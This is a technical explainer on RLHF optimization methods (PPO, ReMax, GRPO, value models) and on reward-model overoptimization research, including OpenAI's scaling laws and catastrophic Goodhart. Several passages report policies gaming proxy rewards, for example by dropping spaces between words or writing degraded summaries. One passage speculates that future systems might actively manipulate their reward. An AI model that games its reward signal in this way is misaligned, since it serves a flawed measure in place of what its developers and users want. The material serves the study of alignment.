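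During the same passes, the program trains the value model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. It then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates the next 512 responses. Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses over about 2,000 iterations.

### Distance from the last policy and from the reference model

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but they measure from different starting points. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, which changes every iteration. If a token's probability rises by just under 20% each time, clipping never takes effect, yet after ten iterations the token is about six times as probable as it was. The KL penalty compares the policy with the frozen reference model, so it grows as these small steps accumulate. It is easy to confuse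 with the KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested as a substitute for clipping, which measured distance from the last policy. That substitute did somewhat worse than clipping, with a best average score of 0.74.

Developers have disagreed about how much the penalty against the reference model matters. Anthropic used a weight of only 0.001 and saw no significant effect. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weight of 0.05 and found the penalty critical for keeping longer runs stable. The two weights are not directly comparable because reward models' scores are on different scales. OpenAI later ran experiments on whether the penalty also prevents overoptimization.

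In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that REINFORCE can make the best response exponentially rare even while the average reward rises. In their constructed example, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training first raises the probability of merely good responses and lowers that of the best one, and it can then take an exponential number of steps to recover. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy is also weak enough to permit the collapse. They solve this by periodically replacing the reference model with the latest policy and using a stronger penalty.

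The proof assumes that the reward is correct, but a learned reward has errors. Although the method solves one problem, it may worsen these errors, because each replacement lets the policy move further from the text on which the reward model was trained.

### The best possible policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which shows what PPO is working towards. For a single prompt, the policy should maximize

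F(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) ]

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

F(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator gives every response a positive weight. To turn these weights into probabilities, divide them by their sum, Z = Σ ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β), and call the result π*:

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives

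F(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives a plain response 90% of the time and a better one the other 10%. The plain response scores 0 and the better one scores 1.

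| KL weight β | Multiplier for the better response | Its probability in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change π*, since it multiplies Z by the same factor as each weight. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a KL weight is meaningful only for a particular reward model. A response that the reference model would never write also has zero probability in π*, however high its score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, is derived by solving the formula for π* for r.

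The formula also shows how much the objective magnifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the response gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight it should have relative to the others. PPO stops well short of π*, because training is finite and a network's weights can't set every response's probability independently. An algorithm that came closer to π* would reproduce these errors more fully.

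### Four models and many details

PPO training involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The reference and reward models only process text, but the policy and value model are also trained, which requires storing gradients, intermediate results and the optimizer's records for each weight. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured GPU memory use with a 7-billion-parameter policy and found that the value model and everything needed to train it took 46%, while the reward model took 4%.

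Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient RLHF* that PPO needs more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which freezes a network's weights and trains small matrices added to them, to reduce PPO's memory use below that of supervised fine-tuning.

Getting PPO to work also depends on details that aren't in its equations. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 for the summarization task alone. For example, they turned off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, a token's probability differs each time the program computes it, so the ratios are not 1 even before the first update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

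The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the token that marks the end of a response. In one example from Huang and colleagues, its output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end. If the policy reaches the length limit before finishing, there is no valid score, so the program assigns −1, which also encourages the policy to finish in time. Many programs also pad short texts with the end token and have the model ignore that token during training, so the model never learns to stop.

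With these details, the largest model's summaries beat the human-written references nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. However, two runs of the smallest model earned a higher penalized reward than its other runs, but the judge preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to omit the spaces between words. Its KL divergence from the reference model was about 50 in one run and 85 in the other, so the penalty did lower the reward for this change, but the gain in score was larger.

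Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem with a basic version of PPO. The reward rose and the training loss settled smoothly, but evaluations by humans and GPT-4 showed no matching improvement in the responses. Longer responses, rising KL divergence, and falling perplexity were more useful warning signs. The falling perplexity meant that the policy was putting more probability on a few set patterns.

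"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" tests many proposed fixes and combines the most effective ones as PPO-max. This method rescales and clips the rewards, applies the KL penalty to each token, trains the value model before the policy starts learning, and mixes in pretraining text as InstructGPT did. On English prompts about harmful topics, human judges preferred the resulting model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%, and the rest were ties. On prompts asking for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. PPO failed completely when it started from a model without SFT.

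### ReMax: the policy's most likely response as a baseline

Li and colleagues argued that PPO solves problems that language models don't have. A value model is useful when experience is slow to collect, because it can estimate how an attempt will end before it does. An attempt at the strategy game StarCraft II might take an hour, while a language model with fewer than 7 billion parameters finishes a response in about ten seconds.

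A value model also helps when the environment is unpredictable, because it averages over chance events. In a game, the same move can lead to different situations. When a language model adds a token, the next situation is always the old text plus that token. The reward model also always gives the same text the same score, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of tokens.

The third difference is that a language model usually gets a single score at the end of its response, and only the KL penalty before that. Writing a response is therefore close to making one large decision, and predicting the reward after every token helps less than it would in a game that awards points throughout.

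These properties suggest going back to REINFORCE, which needs only a response and its score. When Li and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the gradients were very noisy and the reward stayed low. They attributed this to the wide range of scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, scores in one small batch ran from −14.25 to 7.25. Some of that range comes from the prompts, since responses to a request for a story about a best friend score quite differently from responses to a question about New Zealand's capital. REINFORCE would multiply the gradient by −14 for one prompt and by 7 for another, even if both responses were typical for their prompts.

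ReMax gives each prompt its own baseline. The policy writes one response by random sampling and another greedily, by choosing the most probable token at every step. The reward model scores both, and the sampled response's score minus the greedy one's becomes the advantage for every token in the sampled response. If the greedy response scores 1.1, a sampled response that scores 1.5 becomes somewhat more likely, and one that scores 0.8 becomes less likely. As the policy improves, its greedy responses improve too, so the baseline rises without separate training. The reward can still include the KL penalty.

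The greedy response doesn't depend on which response the policy samples, so using its score as a baseline keeps the gradient correct on average. Li and colleagues proved that the baseline also makes the gradient less noisy, but only for a policy with two possible responses, and only until the better one becomes dominant. After that, the baseline can add noise. The evidence for realistic policies comes from experiments, in which ReMax's gradients stayed small and steady while REINFORCE's did not.

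Without a value model, ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. On four 80-gigabyte GPUs, PPO could train Llama 2 7B only by moving the optimizer states to slower memory, and one pass through 33,000 examples took 2.9 hours. ReMax didn't need to move them and took 1.8 hours, or 2.0 hours when it moved them too. ReMax was faster because it trains one network instead of two, which saved more time here than it lost by generating two responses per prompt instead of one. This advantage would shrink for tasks that require very long responses.

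Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They then used GPT-4 to compare the quality of each model's answers to 805 prompts with that of the SFT model's answers.

| Training after SFT | Win rate over the SFT model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 68.3% |
| PPO | 78.3% |
| ReMax | 81.4% |
| DPO, then ReMax | 84.7% |

The three-point gap between ReMax and PPO could be due to chance with this many prompts, and Li and colleagues thought ReMax might have benefited from having fewer settings to tune. The result is good evidence that ReMax can match PPO on ordinary dialogue, but weak evidence that it is better. At least one commercial developer has also discarded the value model, using a ReMax-like variant of PPO described in the *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024).

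ReMax did not correct errors in the scores. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a stronger model, Mistral 7B, with an existing reward model. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Mistral started at 92.78%. Training on 20,000 prompts from one source raised this to 94.78%, but training on 40,000 left it at 92.80%. Each of the other two prompt sources gave a worse result with 40,000 prompts than with 10,000. Li and colleagues attributed the decline to overoptimization.

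### GRPO: a group of responses as a baseline

A single greedy response is only one way to estimate what a policy usually earns on a prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

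If four responses score 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the advantages are 1.54, −0.31, −1.23 and 0. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. The algorithm has become the usual choice for training models to reason, according to *CRAFT* (2026), a paper that applies it to mobile networks.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the score differences are. Scores of 1.005, 0.999, 0.996 and 1.000 would produce the same four advantages, although the differences are a hundred times smaller and may be only noise in the reward model. If all four scores were identical, the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *CATPO* (2026) lists biases from this normalization and from response length among GRPO's known faults, which later variants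 have tried to remove.

PPO, ReMax and GRPO estimate advantages differently, but all three rely on the reward model's scores. A better baseline reduces noise in training but doesn't correct errors in those scores. For example, the reward model might give 0.5 too much to any response that opens with sympathy. If every response to a prompt opens that way, the group average contains the same error, and subtracting it cancels the error. If only some do, their advantages are too high, and GRPO makes sympathetic openings more common. ReMax's greedy baseline has the same weakness. PPO's value model doesn't remove the error either, because it learns to predict the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones.

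### When a value model still helps

Giving every token the same advantage ignores where in the response a mistake occurred. If a model writes forty correct lines of a solution and then makes a mistake, GRPO lowers the probability of all forty along with the mistake. The correct lines will also appear in successful responses, so these unwanted decreases cancel out, but only over many samples. An accurate value model would predict less reward as soon as the mistake appeared, and PPO could then apply most of the correction to the mistake.

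It is difficult to get an accurate value model. Developers often start it from a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did, but a reward model learns from complete responses, and its output partway through one can be far off, as in the summary whose score went from −4.87 to 0.65. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that the starting point made little difference to PPO's final results, though training the value model in advance made the early stages steadier. The starting point mattered more for long chains of reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identified its bias as a main cause of PPO's failure on them, and *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, explains that this bias pushes the policy towards shorter responses.

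Another problem is that the usual λ of 0.95 shrinks the influence of the final reward by 5% with each token it passes on the way back. In a summary of 53 tokens, about 7% of that influence reaches the first token directly. After 1,000 tokens, practically none is left, so the early tokens depend entirely on the value model's predictions. The 2025 remedy was to train the value model before PPO begins and to set λ to 1 when computing the values it should learn. *CVPO* (2026) cites 2025 results in which a PPO variant with an improved value model outperformed GRPO on several kinds of mathematical problems.

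Later researchers found these repairs insufficient. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopted both and still found the value model's learning inadequate, so it proposed a value model that writes out its reasoning before predicting. *TPPO* (2026) compared a value model's predictions with direct estimates of how likely a partly written solution was to succeed. In some cases the model predicted an improvement where the chance of success had fallen, or the reverse. PPO would then reward the wrong step, which is worse than giving every step equal credit. Training the value model to follow changes in the chance of success produced better results than standard PPO.

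A value model that works can reduce the number of responses needed per prompt. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) matched or exceeded a group-based method on mathematical problems while generating only one response per prompt, with models from 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters. Among other techniques, it keeps the value model's predictions within the range of possible rewards. Because the value model is needed only during training, it can also use information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer.

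*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of responses. With larger batches, GRPO matched versions of PPO that relied lightly on the value model's predictions and often outperformed versions that relied on them heavily. This fits the tradeoff between bias and noise, since a larger batch averages out GRPO's noise but not a value model's systematic errors. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO.

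These language-model experiments used mathematics and computer tasks, in which one early mistake can ruin a long response. Chat responses scored by a learned reward model are usually shorter. ReMax's results remain a reasonable guide for these responses, where a value model uses a lot of memory and may add little.

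## OpenAI's overoptimization experiments (2020 and 2022)

PPO, ReMax and GRPO all push up the reward model's score, called the proxy reward because it stands in for another standard, the gold reward. Overoptimization occurs when the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI measured overoptimization twice, with human judges providing the gold reward in 2020 and a large reward model providing it in 2022.

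### Summaries that people liked less as the score rose

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had found that letting a policy move further from the original model produced higher rewards but less natural text. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to find out how far a policy could move before its summaries got worse. They ran PPO against an early version of their reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and varied the strength of the KL penalty, with weaker penalties letting the policy move further. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the human-written references. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, the researchers could convert the reward model's scores into a predicted win rate for each policy and compare it with the labelers' actual preferences.

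With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries better than before. As optimization continued, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the real one fell behind it and then declined. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with the labelers' preferences. Three policies that the team trained against this reward model ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model. At 19 nats, a typical summary from the policy is about 180 million times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model.

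The overoptimized summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they were badly written and full of quirks. A post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics became a misspelled complaint about his putting it off, ending with a crude demand for change. Overoptimization also happens with metrics that aren't learned. When the researchers picked summaries by ROUGE score instead, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model.

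This experiment shows the rise and fall in real people's judgments, so it is the most direct evidence that the effect exists. It shows little about the shape of the curve, because each point requires many human comparisons and locating a peak requires many points.

### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labeling by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A supervised policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

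Next they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO or with best-of-n sampling. The gold model scored the same responses, but neither method used those scores. Gold scores required only computation, so the researchers could track the gold reward throughout training. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

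They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n this needs no measurement, because it depends only on n. Take a response that scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's responses. To win, it has to beat n − 1 other draws, so best-of-n makes it n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning responses gives

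KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

provided that no two responses tie. Best-of-4 is 0.64 nats from the original policy, best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats away, and best-of-60,000 is 10.0 nats away. The distance grows very slowly for the amount of sampling it takes.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of only 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose these answers:

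| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer was among the first ten samples, but a later sample with a higher proxy score replaced it. As n increases, the selected answer's proxy score cannot fall, but its gold score varies erratically on a single question. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

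### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold reward followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The researchers fitted the two coefficients separately for each method and each reward model. They chose the formulas by trying several on the data, so the laws are empirical and not derived from a theory. But after they had settled on the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new results well.

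The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α / 2β, and the gold reward there is α² / 4β

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so

d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold reward there is β d

Suppose, with invented values, that α = 1 and β = 0.5 in both laws.

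| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −0.98 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | −4.00 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | −19.9 | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 1 and has lost all its gains by d = 2. Reinforcement learning peaks at d ≈ 2.72 with a gold reward of about 1.36. Its curve is flat near the top, and the gold reward stays within about 10% of its maximum between 4 and 16 nats. Stopping somewhat late in this example therefore loses little, but by 55 nats the policy is no better than the original.

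The logarithmic law can't be right for very small d, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which removes the problem, but the new formula made much worse predictions at larger distances.

### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Larger proxy reward models could be optimized further before the gold reward fell, and they led to higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small drop in β has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

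More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a pairwise loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Extra training steps on the same comparisons barely lowered the loss. Averaged over model sizes, it was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

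The researchers also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This surprised the researchers, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization, since it started from better responses. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are tiny by current standards, so this is poor evidence that much stronger models would overoptimize no more than these did.

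### The KL penalty as early stopping

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n had gained more and overoptimized more than PPO. Best-of-n only chooses among responses from the original policy. PPO changes the policy in steps, each building on the last, and some of the change doesn't affect the reward. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't correspond to the same amount of optimization in the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

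None of the PPO runs described so far had a KL penalty against the initial policy. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold reward was about the same whether a strong penalty held the policy there or an unpenalized policy was passing through. The penalty made training settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early.

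Penalized policies did, however, have higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones at the same KL divergence. The penalty had led PPO to concentrate its changes to the policy on whatever the proxy rewarded, but none of the additional score showed up in the gold reward. A developer watching only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty was improving the policy.

The researchers warned that this result might be especially sensitive to the training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. The result also concerns only the quality of responses at a given distance, so it doesn't contradict the experience of Zheng and colleagues, who needed the penalty to keep long runs stable. If the penalty works like early stopping, choosing its coefficient amounts to choosing a stopping point, and the proxy reward doesn't show where that point should be.

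PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, which also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. In these experiments, those limits seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart's law. It divides the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds, according to why the measure fails.

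Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. Among responses with a very high total, some are very good and others are fairly good with a lucky error, so their average gold reward is lower than their scores suggest. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

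When both means are 0 and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold reward of 1.5. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the fraction is 0.8 and the expected gold reward is 2.4. The same formula holds approximately for any noise that stays within a narrow range.

The fraction is positive however large the noise, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. Noise of this sort can shrink the gains from optimization, but it can't make the expected gold reward fall. The measured gold reward does fall, so the noise can't be the whole explanation.

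Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimization mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model could learn to give them higher scores. PPO would then train the policy to write answers longer than any in the data, and the score would keep rising even after additional text stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts.

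In causal Goodhart, the feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but adding words to an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments the effect would look much like noise, since some of the optimization would be wasted on length.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. They thought future systems might be able to, and that the scaling laws they had found could then stop holding.

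On this reading, α reflects the losses to noise, β reflects how inaccurately the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, and larger reward models have a lower β because they are more robust. This is plausible, but the experiments measured only the total gold reward, not each kind of error, so the curves don't show whether this division is correct.

### A gold standard that is itself a model

The most important limit of the 2022 experiments is that no person judged the responses. The experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, so they cannot show where the large one departs from what people want. This includes cases where a labeler approves of something that only looks right, like the robot hand that Christiano and colleagues' evaluators believed was grasping an object.

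The riddle is an example of this limit. The gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, 0.48, so according to its scores, sampling 30,000 answers had produced one better than the correct answer.

The proxies also resembled the gold model more closely than any reward model resembles a person. All of them used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share mistakes, and optimizing a shared mistake raises both scores. This would make overoptimization look milder than it is. The labels were also more consistent than human labels, because one gold model produced them all and always scored the same response the same way. The 2020 experiment with human labelers showed the same rise and fall, which supports the shape of the curve, but the values of α and β and the position of any peak are specific to this setup. Gao and colleagues tested only InstructGPT's prompts and one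 other environment, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, where the curves looked similar.

### Why the square root

Both laws use the square root of the KL divergence because rewards vary simply with it. Anthropic noticed that the reward model's score rose almost linearly with that square root during PPO training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains this relationship with a series expansion.

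Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount δ. The original policy wasn't trained on this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum, and the average reward changes in proportion to δ. KL divergence is at its minimum at the starting point, so its slope there is zero and it grows in proportion to δ². The gain in reward therefore grows with the square root of KL.

For example, suppose a policy has two equally likely responses, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0. Raising the better response's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the original policy. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.2 and produces a divergence of 0.082 nats, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

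Anthropic's researchers took the straight line as a sign that the policy changes only a little during most of RLHF. They conjectured that while the changes are small, the policy is only concentrating on behaviors it already had, and that a departure from the line might mean it is learning new ones.

The argument relies on an expansion that is not guaranteed to hold as far as the policies moved, which was up to about 100 nats. At 10 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is already about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the initial policy. That is a small change for each token of a long response but an enormous one for the response as a whole.

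### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, obtained the square root without assuming that the change is small. They also included the number of comparisons, which had behaved irregularly in the 2022 experiments.

Their mathematical model treats alignment as a selection problem. There is a large collection of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. A dataset records M comparisons between pairs of responses, and the initial policy knows nothing about the rewards. Any policy that uses the data and stays within K nats of the initial policy can then improve the average gold reward by at most

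σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof finds one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller one applies. The limit from K uses a standard inequality from information theory. It says that moving K nats away from a distribution can raise the average of a quantity by at most K/t plus a term that depends on how often the original distribution produces extreme values. For a normal distribution that term is tσ²/2, so for every positive t

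gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(2K)/2 and their sum is σ√(2K). A policy can raise its average reward only by favoring high rewards, and in a normal distribution high rewards quickly become so rare that favoring them requires a large divergence.

The number of comparisons, M, limits how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the roughly 2pM responses. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln N), so the gain is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)), whether or not the labels are noisy.

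Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable policy can come within a constant factor of the bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K suitable responses and picks the best. When labels are noisy, it ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won, which works nearly as well with enough comparisons.

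Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. If σ and p are both 1, the limit from the data is 4.7 with 30,000 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so ten times as many labels raise it by about 10%. The bound also suggests that the amount of optimization, K, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit.

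The theory explains why the gold reward reaches a ceiling, but not why it falls with further optimization. In the proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, which is presumably why the gold reward declines.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design on a larger scale to test the dependence on M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard, and the proxies had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts people had submitted to a public chatbot comparison site. The researchers paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, optimized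 against every proxy, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. A line in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, too close to 99.2% to tell the two apart with ten data points. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better by a statistically significant margin, with fits of 97% to 99%. The researchers also drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of the choices. The fits then fell to about 95% or 96%, and for the smallest proxy the line without the square root was slightly better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the peaks grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

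The researchers used best-of-n and policy tilting in this experiment and didn't train any policy with PPO. Policy tilting applies the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective to the 8,192 sampled responses. Neither method can produce a response that the original policy didn't write or move more than about 9 nats from that policy. PPO can move further and generates kinds of text that no sample contained, where the scores are likely to have the worst errors. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing policy training and human preferences next. They also point to a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods.

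### When a KL penalty fails

The limit from K depends on extreme gold rewards being very rare. A proxy reward also contains errors, and if extreme errors are not rare enough, the proxy has no such limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model.

The condition is that the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A power law such as 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, but a normal distribution is not.

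Suppose a policy raises its average score by about 10 through rare responses that score above t. It has to produce them with probability 10/t. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the original model's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ and when it is e^−t.

| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with tail 1/t³ (nats) | KL with tail e^−t (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
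| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats however extreme the responses are, but with the power law it falls towards zero as they get more extreme, so even a severe KL penalty wouldn't prevent them. The resulting policy writes like the original model nearly all the time but occasionally produces a response with an extremely high score. If the true quality of responses is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original can't be noticeably better than it. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

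The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO will find them. Under the power law, the original model scores above 1,000 only once in a billion responses, and PPO can reinforce only the responses it samples. Kwa and colleagues agree that the result depends on how training proceeds, and they think a policy with a growing divergence is more likely than one with a vanishing divergence. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In those setups, a policy that already earns large rewards from rare errors can gain more by making those errors more extreme, and it can stay at the KL target by letting its ordinary responses get worse.

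Kwa and colleagues tested whether the condition holds for two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with the larger model, 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores of the chat responses were close to a normal distribution, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, using a method designed to find attacks on chat models. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have been 13.35 nats from the chat model and gained less than 0.03 in reward. These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed, although no search can cover all possible sequences.

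A developer can also rule out the problem by clipping the reward to a fixed range, since a bounded score has no heavy tail. This is harmless if the extreme scores were errors, but if they were accurate, it removes information the system needs. A system that trades stocks, for example, would get the same score for a bad day as for a ruinous loss.

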